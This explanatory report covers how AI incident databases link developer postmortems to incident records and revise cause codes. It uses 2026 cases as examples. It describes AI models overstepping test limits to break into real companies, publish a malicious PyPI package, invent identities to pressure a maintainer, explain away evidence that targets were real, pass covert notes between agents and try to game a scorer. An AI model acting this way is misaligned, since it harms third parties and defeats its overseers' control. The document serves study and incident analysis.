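# Linking AI incident records to developer postmortems and revising their cause codes

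## What an incident record holds and what a developer's postmortem adds

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or nearly does. Several organisations keep public databases of these events so that engineers, regulators and researchers can learn from them. Most entries start from news coverage. Journalists can often establish what a system did and whom it harmed, but the records that explain why are usually open only to the company behind the system. Some companies later publish their own investigation, which may give a different cause from the one on file. A company can also revise its own findings. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, revised its account of a group of incidents six weeks after publishing it.

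Suppose a county library asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks through software tools with little supervision, to remove duplicate entries from its list of borrowers. The agent deletes all 40,000 accounts instead. A local newspaper runs the story, the library issues a statement, and a technology site publishes an interview. An editor at an incident database reads all this and writes a short account of the event, called the *incident record*. Each document the editor attaches to the record is a *report*, whether it comes from a newspaper, a court or a company.

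A coder may then choose a label from a fixed list, perhaps "software malfunction", to say why the accounts vanished. That label is a *cause code*, and the written definitions and rules for choosing among the labels make up the *codebook*. Here "software malfunction" is a *press-era code*, because the coder had only press coverage and the library's statement. Two months later the agent's developer publishes a *postmortem*, an investigation of an incident by the organisation that built or ran the system. The developer has read the agent's logs and gives a different cause.

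A codebook can settle many questions about how to code an incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 events involving AI agents and counts harm as realised only if a real party suffered a consequence. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a user's data. A paper on the attack called it a "real-world exploit" in its title, but the registry's coders entered it as demonstrated because nobody had documented a harmed customer. They marked a field as missing when the source did not establish it. They still had to flag 113 of the 487 records as debatable on causal role, which includes fairly basic questions such as whether the AI acted or a person acted on its output.

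### Evidence and summary in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database (AIID), which the Responsible AI Collaborative maintains, separates its evidence from its own summary of that evidence. Atherton and McGregor (2026) write in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, "A report is evidence; an incident ID is an editorial synthesis," where the incident ID is the numbered incident record.

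Editors store each report with its own title, author, date and full text. They may remove advertisements and menus but may not paraphrase. They write the incident record themselves, with a cautious title, a date, a description of around 500 characters, and fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer (whoever put the system to use), the harmed parties and the systems involved. An optional note explains choices that a later editor could not easily reconstruct. Editors file a second article about the same event, or a lawsuit over it, under the existing incident number. When the postmortem came out, they would therefore add it to the library's existing record as another report.

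According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), submissions to the AIID are mostly news articles, with some academic articles, legal filings and social media posts. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a March 2026 count of 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents, or about four per incident.

Some records have many more reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026) concerns a Claude model that reportedly broke into a real company's systems during a security test. The page lists sixteen reports below the editors' summary, two of them published by Anthropic, but shows no cause code. Anthropic had not disclosed when the intrusion happened, so the editors used the date of first public disclosure and explained this in a note.

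That absence is understandable, given how events enter the database. An event has to pass a rough causal test: the harm probably would not have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. The library incident easily meets this test, regardless of why the agent deleted the accounts. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that an incident title is not a finding of "legal liability or technical causation". Cause codes come from separate classification schemes that the AIID hosts alongside its records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) observes that none of these schemes covers the whole database.

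### How the OECD monitor builds an entry

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor in which language models do most of what the AIID's editors do by hand. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, groups articles about the same event and passes on the groups that relate to AI. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, where harm occurred, and hazards, where it plausibly could have, and discards any that are neither.

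The models then classify the articles one at a time, and the entry takes the most common label. If two of an entry's three articles are classified as hazards, the entry becomes a hazard even if the group as a whole was first classified as an incident. Another model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and fields such as harm type and severity from three articles in different outlets. It also compares the new entry with the ten most similar entries already in the monitor and checks whether any of them belong together. The OECD analyses about 1,000 AI-related events a day. In one place it reports finding around 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another around 30. It does not independently verify the articles' claims.

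The monitor adds articles to an entry for four days after an event, and the OECD expects later articles to be wrongly recorded as a separate event. Coverage of the library postmortem would arrive two months too late to be added to the original entry.

Each entry also displays a model-written reason for its label, and these reasons can differ between entries on the same events. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), dated 30 July, covers three intrusions. For that entry, the model wrote that the system's "use directly led to this harm" and listed harm to rights and to reputation. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* covers the same intrusions and the company's subsequent safety changes. For this one, the model wrote of a "malfunction (due to misconfiguration of test environments)" and listed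 economic or property harm along with harm to reputation.

Under the OECD's definition, an event is an incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm. The model needed only one of those three terms to apply, so neither sentence should be read as a cause code. A researcher who searched these reasons for "malfunction" would find the Anthropic intrusions in one entry and miss them in the other.

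### What only the developer holds

What would an investigator need in order to say why an agent failed? Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes into system factors, which are choices in design and training; contextual factors, which are the task, tools and information the agent had to work with; and cognitive errors, which are lapses in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. (They use that last term for patterns in behaviour and do not assume a human-like mind.) Testing such explanations takes activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and details of the tools. Public databases do not collect these. Applied to the library, the list looks roughly like this:

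| Evidence | Who usually has it | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Missing accounts, public statements | Anyone | What the agent did and who lost by it |
| Standing instructions and the staff member's request | Developer, partly the library | Whether somebody asked for the deletion |
| The agent's written reasoning | Developer | Whether the agent had registered a limit and overrode it |
| Tool calls and error messages | Developer, partly the library | Whether the duplicate finder returned the wrong list |
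| Training records and change logs | Developer | Whether a recent update introduced the behaviour |
| The same model version and settings | Developer | Whether the failure recurs on a rerun, and what prevents it |

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Users could see the outputs, but the explanation came from a company statement, which attributed them to a change in the system prompt, the chatbot's standing instructions. The AIID's record on Luda, a Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minority groups, lists "distributional bias" as the technical cause, a label that a coder can assign from public material. Ezell and colleagues note that inside information could make such a label more precise, for example by showing whether the instructions given to human raters had skewed the feedback used in training.

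Even with full access, a developer may not be able to determine the cause. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, "may have played a part" in combination. Developers also keep evidence for a limited time. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers arrange for nothing to be stored by default. If the library took two months to complain, the developer might have few records left to examine.

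Developers don't see everything either. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The library knows which permissions it gave the agent and how the loss affected its borrowers, but the developer may not know either. Sidhu and colleagues add that finding causes requires organisational records, such as who approved a change and which safeguards were supposed to be in place. A postmortem that covers only the model's behaviour can leave these out.

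Company statements vary widely in how much of this they disclose. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an “AI Incident Response”* asks that a response from the allegedly responsible party explain what happened, why, and what the party is doing about it. In one of its examples, a Knightscope security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a Californian shopping centre in 2016. The company's response included the distance its robots had travelled without a reported incident and the number of sensors on each. The database accepts this as a response but notes that it included little about prevention. A full postmortem rests on an investigation, which can uncover events that no outsider had noticed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs for *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and the two victims it could reach at first had not detected the intrusions.

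### Malfunction, misuse or misalignment

For some causes the public evidence is good enough. If a delivery robot hits a lamp post in front of a camera, an outsider can say quite a lot. The trouble is worst where the answer depends on what somebody intended or on what the system had taken into account, and three common labels differ in just this way:

- *Malfunction*: the system fails to do what its design or task called for, and nobody intended the harm.
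- *Misuse*: a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm.
- *Misalignment*: the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want.

The last definition follows Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which acknowledges that its definition is narrower than much of the literature. The paper separately classifies harm as a mistake when the system did not know that its outputs would lead to harm. Distinguishing a mistake from misalignment therefore depends on what the system knew, which reporters cannot observe directly.

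The library could have lost the same 40,000 accounts that night in any of three ways, and the newspaper could well have printed the same story each time. In the first, a faulty tool returns every account as a duplicate and the agent deletes them all. In the second, an employee with a grudge tells the agent to delete everything. In the third, the agent restates the instruction to leave active accounts alone in its written reasoning, then decides to delete them anyway because an empty list contains no duplicates. A coder would want to label these malfunction, misuse and misalignment respectively.

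The Copilot attack is a real example of this problem. Working from public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a trusted user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They would want the logs and the model's reasoning traces to decide. Even the traces would need careful interpretation, since the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the process that produced its actions.

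Codebooks can blur the labels further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists loss of control under "Risks from malfunctions", next to reliability problems. A misaligned agent would most naturally fall under loss of control, so a coder who followed that scheme could file the disobedient library agent and the faulty duplicate finder together. Atherton and McGregor describe misuse, failure and security as lenses that may overlap. If an outsider had used a borrower's address field to hide the command to delete everything, both misuse and security would fit. So when a postmortem contradicts a press-era code, the developer may have found new facts or may be using the words differently.

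The editor who opens the library's postmortem must therefore answer four questions. How can the editor confirm that the document concerns this event and link it to the right record? If the postmortem gives a different cause, how can the editor revise the code so that readers can see who changed it and on what evidence? How far should anyone trust a company's account of its own failure when outsiders cannot check the logs? And should the database keep "software malfunction", the best reading of what was public at the time, once a better-informed code exists?

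## How Anthropic changed its account of four incidents in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents. Within a day it had identified three among 141,006 test runs, and on 30 July it published its first account of them. It was then still trying to reach one of the three affected organisations.

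All three incidents began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and tries to retrieve hidden information, the flag, by breaking into a practice target. Irregular, one of Anthropic's outside evaluation partners, supplied the test environments. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could look for the flag. The environments did have internet access, because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models also ran without the filters that block cyberattacks in released products, since the tests measure what a model can do without them.

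Three models entered real systems as a result. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's infrastructure. An unreleased research model lost contact with its practice target, searched for alternatives and broke into another company's application.

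### The July diagnosis

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", though it said the distinction was not perfectly sharp. The harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Anthropic's main reason was that the prompt had given the models false information, which led them, "arguably reasonably" in its view, to take real systems for simulated ones. Models in a capture-the-flag exercise are also told to attack something, so the attacks were in line with the task, and the reviewers saw no model pursuing a goal of its own. The models had used a connection that somebody had left open, whereas OpenAI's had exploited an unknown flaw to get out. Finally, the research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

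Some facts in the same post fit this diagnosis badly. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it never stopped because of this. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then argued itself out of this concern, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026, and did not return to it. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed, and that even the research model went too far before stopping.

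The diagnosis therefore depended on the claim that the models had sincerely and reasonably believed the internet was a simulation. If so, they had made a mistake, and most of the fault lay with the people who left the connection open. Anthropic's evidence was that the models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning.

### An incident with deliberate internet access

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed an incident of its own. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread across ten of the runs, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to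 pressure a maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so that they could download the tools they needed. In the July incidents, an accidental connection, a false prompt and troubling behaviour by the model had always occurred together, so it was hard to tell what caused the behaviour or what the models would have done without the first two. In AISI's test there was no accidental connection, and Mythos 5 still acted against outsiders.

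The test also allows a rough comparison between models. Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35. None of the other five models did so in their 44 combined runs. Something specific to Mythos 5 seems to have contributed to this behavior. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and materials for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

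AISI did not attribute the incident to the model alone. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people, and AISI had no dedicated real-time monitor for the evaluation. But the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended. AISI said in August that it could not yet be certain how far the agent had believed the scenario was fictional.

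Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, departs from the company's July position. It attributes the incidents to "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues", namely motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic called this finding preliminary and had not yet determined how far the models knew they were on the real internet. It also thought its own test set-up had contributed by telling the models something untrue. The change of diagnosis therefore dates from 31 August, nine days before the full assessment in September.

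### The fourth incident

Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* on 9 September 2026. The assessment added a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and took place that January. In July, the company had dated the earliest incidents to April.

The first review had missed it because an AI agent, searching for test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, overlooked a whole set of them. Staff found that set in August while gathering transcripts, the full records of test runs, for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar or worse severity. Coverage was far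 better than in July, but the search still depended on one of the company's own models to recognise misconduct by others.

In the Opus 4.6 incident, the model accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognised that the task was now impossible, and tried to abort it. A fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working, and the model tried to give up seven more times during the run. It also broke into a third party's system and read one person's personal information. The model raised the possibility that the system belonged to an unrelated outsider in only 1% of the passages of its written reasoning, and it did not ask in any of them whether it had permission. Anthropic was less worried about this incident than about the others, largely because the model had tried to stop, and has analysed it in much less depth.

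### Testing what the models believed

Anthropic now concluded that the models' behaviour reflected two forms of misalignment. *Biased reasoning* means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify the action the model is already taking. *Recklessness* means continuing to attempt a task even when this could cause harm. The company had described milder cases of both in earlier reports on its models.

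Researchers tested the July explanation by *resampling*. They took the transcript of an incident up to a chosen point, changed some of the evidence in it, had the model continue from there many times, and counted how often it took each action. If Mythos 5 had gone ahead because it took its surroundings for a simulation, stronger signs that they were real should have made it go ahead less often.

When Mythos 5 was about to publish the package, stronger evidence of a real system raised the share of continuations in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of continuations, whichever evidence it saw. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to publish it in 22% of continuations.

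A second test compared Mythos 5's reading of the evidence with that of separate copies of the model. The copies saw each result from the incident without the history leading up to it, and judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly reached that conclusion in its written reasoning in three cases, or about 1% of its actions. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model was volunteering its views and did not address the question for 27% of its actions. But that silence doesn't easily explain the whole gap, because for another 72% of its actions the model described the evidence as part of the simulation.

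The researchers also paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it had committed to its plan, up to about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, the figure had fallen to about 15%, even though evidence that the environment was real had been growing. The model admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when told its reply was a private note operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retracted the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%.

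These answers contradict one another, so they cannot all be honest reports of what the model believed. But Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading in its reasoning. Tools that try to translate a model's internal activity into words gave only weak hints. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, one such tool's description included a signal that the environment was real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treated the result as inconclusive.

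### Different findings for the other two models

One reason for optimism in July was that the research model had stopped on its own. But when researchers replayed its run from the moment it recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but the original outcome now looks partly like luck. The model had also spent a long time testing whether the internet was real before reaching the wrong answer. Its reasoning treated 31% of the evidence from that period as a sign of a real system, while a separate copy of the model put the figure at 66%.

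One result suggests that the test's design contributed to this model's behavior. The original exercise shut the target down automatically after 24 hours and gave the model no way to end the task without penalty. When researchers changed the instructions to let the model do so if the environment had failed, it ended the task every time, within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. In answers to follow-up questions, it described the company as real, not simulated, 89% of the time. It also claimed authorisation 75% of the time, but when researchers asked who had granted it, its answer was always that nobody had. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed how often the model acted against the real site, which was about 69% of continuations without the record and 67% with it. A notice on the site that access was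 not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero. These results suggest that clearer limits in the original prompt would have helped.

It is less clear how long such limits would have held. In July Anthropic thought Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had explained what was in scope. In a later test on Mythos 5, a reminder of the scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The company saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely. Those reminders came after the model had already begun to go wrong, so a rule stated at the start might work better. But it would have to hold for much longer, because the runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work.

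### What Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic wrote that it should have been more cautious about the models' beliefs, because it had relied only on "what Claude said it believed". It explained that its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The retraction was fairly narrow. Anthropic withdrew its inference that the models believed what they said, and with it the idea that their mistake had been reasonable, but not its finding that somebody had misconfigured the environment.

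Anthropic still trusts models' written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It is less sure how to interpret resampling. Other AI models classified most of the outputs behind the percentages, and staff could not check them all. The company is most confident in comparisons between conditions, such as the continuations with and without added evidence, and advises more caution with any single rate. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. For someone assigning cause codes, the finding that stronger evidence did not change Mythos 5's behaviour probably supports the new diagnosis better than any one figure for how often the model admitted something.

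The assessment also includes a cause missing from the July post. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on a few tasks meant to teach appropriate boundaries, such as an impossible task on which the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. The other was trained without them, partly because staff suspected that these tasks made the model lazy. Employees found the second version much more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. In a later experiment, graders scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The released model averaged about 4.1, compared with 2.8 for a version trained with more tasks of this kind. The company still could not identify a single root cause.

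Outsiders could hardly have discovered this. It is the sort of organisational record that Sidhu and colleagues consider necessary for finding causes, and a cause code based on press reports could not have reflected it. Anthropic corrected two details of the September text the next day, including the number of neighbouring systems the research model had penetrated, which it changed from several to one.

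### How the press and the OECD monitor described the events

Early coverage had little information beyond the statements of the organisations involved. On 4 August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and was unsure what the agents had understood. In its comment to Axios, Anthropic emphasised testing, citing the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely.

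The OECD monitor has two entries on the July incidents. The one that mentions misconfigured test environments is closer to Anthropic's first account. News of the September assessment came long after the monitor's four-day limit for the entry dated 30 July, so that news could only have produced another entry.

Some outlets adopted the new diagnosis soon after 9 September. Gooding (2026) named both behaviours on 10 September in the headline of a post for the security company Socket, *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude's PyPI Attack*. Others drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same document. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* called the matter "a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures", because the same partner had built all four evaluations.

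A shared supplier explains well why four models could reach the internet when they should not have been able to. It does not explain what they did next, which differed from model to model, or Mythos 5's conduct in AISI's test, where the internet access was intentional. The argument also leaves out Anthropic's own part in the operational failure. In its August post, the company acknowledged that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

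In October, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) described severe overreach and dishonesty by the model in the AISI incident. A coder who worked only from news published after September could still have given the four Anthropic incidents either an operational code or a misalignment code, depending on which article they read.

### Independent evidence so far

Anthropic had been discussing an outside review with METR since July, and by 9 September the two had signed an agreement. It gave METR access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and let Anthropic employees share confidential information with METR's investigators. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. That term ended on 4 November if counted from the announcement, but as of early December METR does not appear to have published any findings on the four incidents.

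Two other METR publications from the same weeks are easy to mistake for the missing report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses a different Anthropic document and relies on that document alone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could still share its main conclusions. Neither publication confirms or contradicts the September diagnosis.

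The closest thing to outside confirmation comes from AISI and concerns its own incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in simulated versions of the original test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, though the problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

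AISI's finding about the model agrees closely with what Anthropic found in its own transcripts. AISI is not entirely disinterested, since its own choices had enabled the behaviour and a finding about the model draws some attention away from those choices. However, AISI (2026) presented the alignment work as an additional dimension of the incident and kept its earlier findings about security and monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, 23 October, is a separate analysis of the nine Mythos 5 runs.

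### Where the two diagnoses conflict

As explanations of how the harm came about, the July and September diagnoses are largely compatible. Anthropic still believes that the four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended, and it calls the configuration error their "proximate cause". The behaviour of the models also made a difference. When researchers placed other models at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, Claude Opus 5 held back every time on the next turn, while Mythos 5 did so about 23% of the time. With the same open connection, a different model might well have left PyPI alone. (At the research model's decision point, Opus 5 almost never held back, so the result does not carry over to every situation.)

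Each event therefore has at least two contributing causes, and they vary:

| Event | Contribution of the test set-up | Contribution of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Open connection, no stated scope, a real company with the target's name | Knew the company was real and did not check for permission |
| Mythos 5 | Open connection, no stated scope | Explained away signs of a real system and carried on when they grew stronger |
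| Research model | Open connection, target shut down partway through | Favoured evidence of a simulation; stopped, but rarely did so on replay |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Open connection, abort command that did not work | Hardly considered that the system might belong to an outsider |
| Mythos 5 at AISI | Deliberate internet access, some misconfigured prompts, no live monitoring | Tried to deceive real people, with invalid reasons for calling them simulated |

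Anthropic's July and September accounts conflict mainly over whether the models' mistake was reasonable. In July the company judged the models' actions mainly against what they seemed to believe, and by that standard an agent that attacks a system it thinks is fake has not done much wrong. In September it also considered how the models had formed that belief and whether they would have acted differently without it. Mythos 5 did poorly on both counts. Opus 4.7's belief was about whether it had permission, a question it had barely examined.

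A coder could accept all of these findings and still be unsure which label to apply. Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment requires the system to cause harm knowingly. Mythos 5 comes close to meeting it, because it often acknowledged possible harm around the time it chose its plan, but Anthropic did not find that it was knowingly deceiving anyone about its surroundings. The early Opus 4.6 model seems to have barely considered the question, so its intrusion would be a mistake under a strict reading of the definition. Anthropic counts biased reasoning and recklessness as misalignment without requiring the model to know it is causing harm. The difference between "operational failure" and "misaligned behaviour" therefore comes partly from new evidence and partly from a broader idea of alignment failure.

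## Linking a postmortem to the right record

An editor has to work out which event a postmortem describes before using it to question a cause code. The developer of the library's agent may not name the library in its postmortem, and might mention only a public-sector customer that lost roughly 40,000 user accounts after asking an agent to tidy a database. This could be the event on file, a similar event at another library, or something the database has never recorded. Matching the postmortem to the wrong record would attach one event's cause to another. If the editor misses the right record, its cause code would remain "software malfunction", and the editor might also create a second record of the same event, which would inflate the incident count.

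Statisticians call this kind of problem record linkage. They ask how much more often two records agree on a detail when they describe the same event than when they don't. Suppose the database has 1,366 incident records, the AIID's count in March 2026, and exactly one of them concerns the event in the postmortem. Before any comparison, the odds that it is the library's record are 1 to 1,365. If 95% of true matches and 20% of false ones name the same developer, agreement on the developer multiplies the odds by only 4.75. A loss of about 40,000 accounts might agree in 80% of true matches and 0.1% of false ones, which multiplies the odds by 800. Together, the two details bring the odds to nearly 3 to 1 in favour. If the postmortem also gives the same week, and dates agree that closely in 90% of true matches and 1% of false ones, the odds rise to about 250 to 1. (The multiplication assumes that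 the details are independent of each other, which is rarely quite true.)

Editors don't need to do this arithmetic for every document, but it explains why one distinctive detail can be stronger evidence of a match than several generic ones. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to search for system names, locations, case names and distinctive phrases before creating a record. If the match is still unclear, editors should keep the document and ask for a review.

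### How two companies found they had the same incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a good test because the two companies involved began by investigating it separately. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published first and dated 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had entered part of the company's production systems and reached internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face had analysed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model had powered the agent. It assumed there was an attacker, who might have used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or a freely downloadable one, and it notified law enforcement. Someone coding the incident from this document alone would probably have chosen misuse as the cause.

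OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to unexpected behaviour in one of the company's cybersecurity evaluations. According to OpenAI's August technical report, nothing at that point suggested a connection between this behaviour and the break-in.

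On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in. OpenAI therefore thought the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found the same outside account and the network name of an OpenAI server. Few unrelated incidents would share all of these details.

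The next day, OpenAI (2026) announced that a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had driven the incident during an internal test with reduced safeguards. OpenAI's account involved no human attacker, so there was little reason left to code the incident as misuse.

The AIID's editors had no credentials to compare, but they could easily match OpenAI's post to Hugging Face's disclosure because the post referred directly to it. They created Incident 1604 on 22 July. The AI Incident Database (2026) dates the incident to 11 July, which the editors inferred from Hugging Face's remark that the intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend. OpenAI's August report supported this date by placing the compromise of those systems between 11 and 13 July.

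### What the later disclosures added

Hugging Face published a fuller account on 27 July, according to the programmer Simon Willison. It was 23 pages long, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to it. OpenAI updated its own post on 28 July. The unreleased model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release, and the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. On 5 August, two OpenAI employees told a security conference that the agents had begun leaving notes for each other in May. Tom's Hardware covered the talk in *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out*.

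The longest documents came out together on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report was 37 pages long, and a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, was 91 (Fortune, 2026). In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026) described events disclosed in OpenAI's report as warning signs that the company had missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, for example, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to a run of the same evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

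OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published the same day, described the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. It named four contributing patterns: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents.

The two investigations differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. In July, OpenAI wrote that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that they seemed mainly to want to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's August summary has elements of both explanations. It describes looking up solutions online as a primary reason for the attack, but adds that many agents continued days after finding the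 correct answer because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it.

These documents can be hard to match by keyword. OpenAI called the main model a "pre-release model" on 21 July, an "internal-only research prototype" a week later and "Internal Model 1" in the August summary. METR calls what appears to be the same model "HPIM", short for "highly-persistent internal model". The counts also differ. Hugging Face's 17,000 events came from its log of the attacker's actions. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged, and estimated that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. These figures measure different things, so the gap between them is not evidence of two incidents.

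### Applying the tests for same, variant and related incidents

The AIID puts all reports of the same event in one record, including documents that add victims, correct figures or report a regulator's findings. A *variant* is a separate event that involves the same AI system and has substantially similar causes and harms. If two events share something important, such as an actor or a mechanism, but do not meet all the conditions for a variant, editors can link them as *related incidents*. This link does not imply a common cause.

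The accounts by Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR therefore all belong to Incident 1604. Only OpenAI's is strictly a postmortem, since Hugging Face was the victim and METR an outside investigator, but all three need to be linked in the same way. The accounts differ on motive, which is a reason to record who made each claim but not a good reason to open a second record.

OpenAI's technical report also covers events outside the attack on Hugging Face, and the tests give different results for them:

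| Event in OpenAI's report | Suggested treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May: agents used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users to create a repository on the site | New record, related to Incident 1604 | OpenAI found no evidence of a connection and did not identify the model |
| 26 June to 4 July: agents took control of an internal OpenAI service, which then failed | Debatable | The main research model took part, but the known harm stayed inside OpenAI |
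| 9 July: an agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform | Part of Incident 1604 | Agents used the application as a base for the attack on Hugging Face |
| 19 July: a different internal model gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | Related incident, if recorded at all | A different model was involved, and the activity did not contribute to the earlier break-in |

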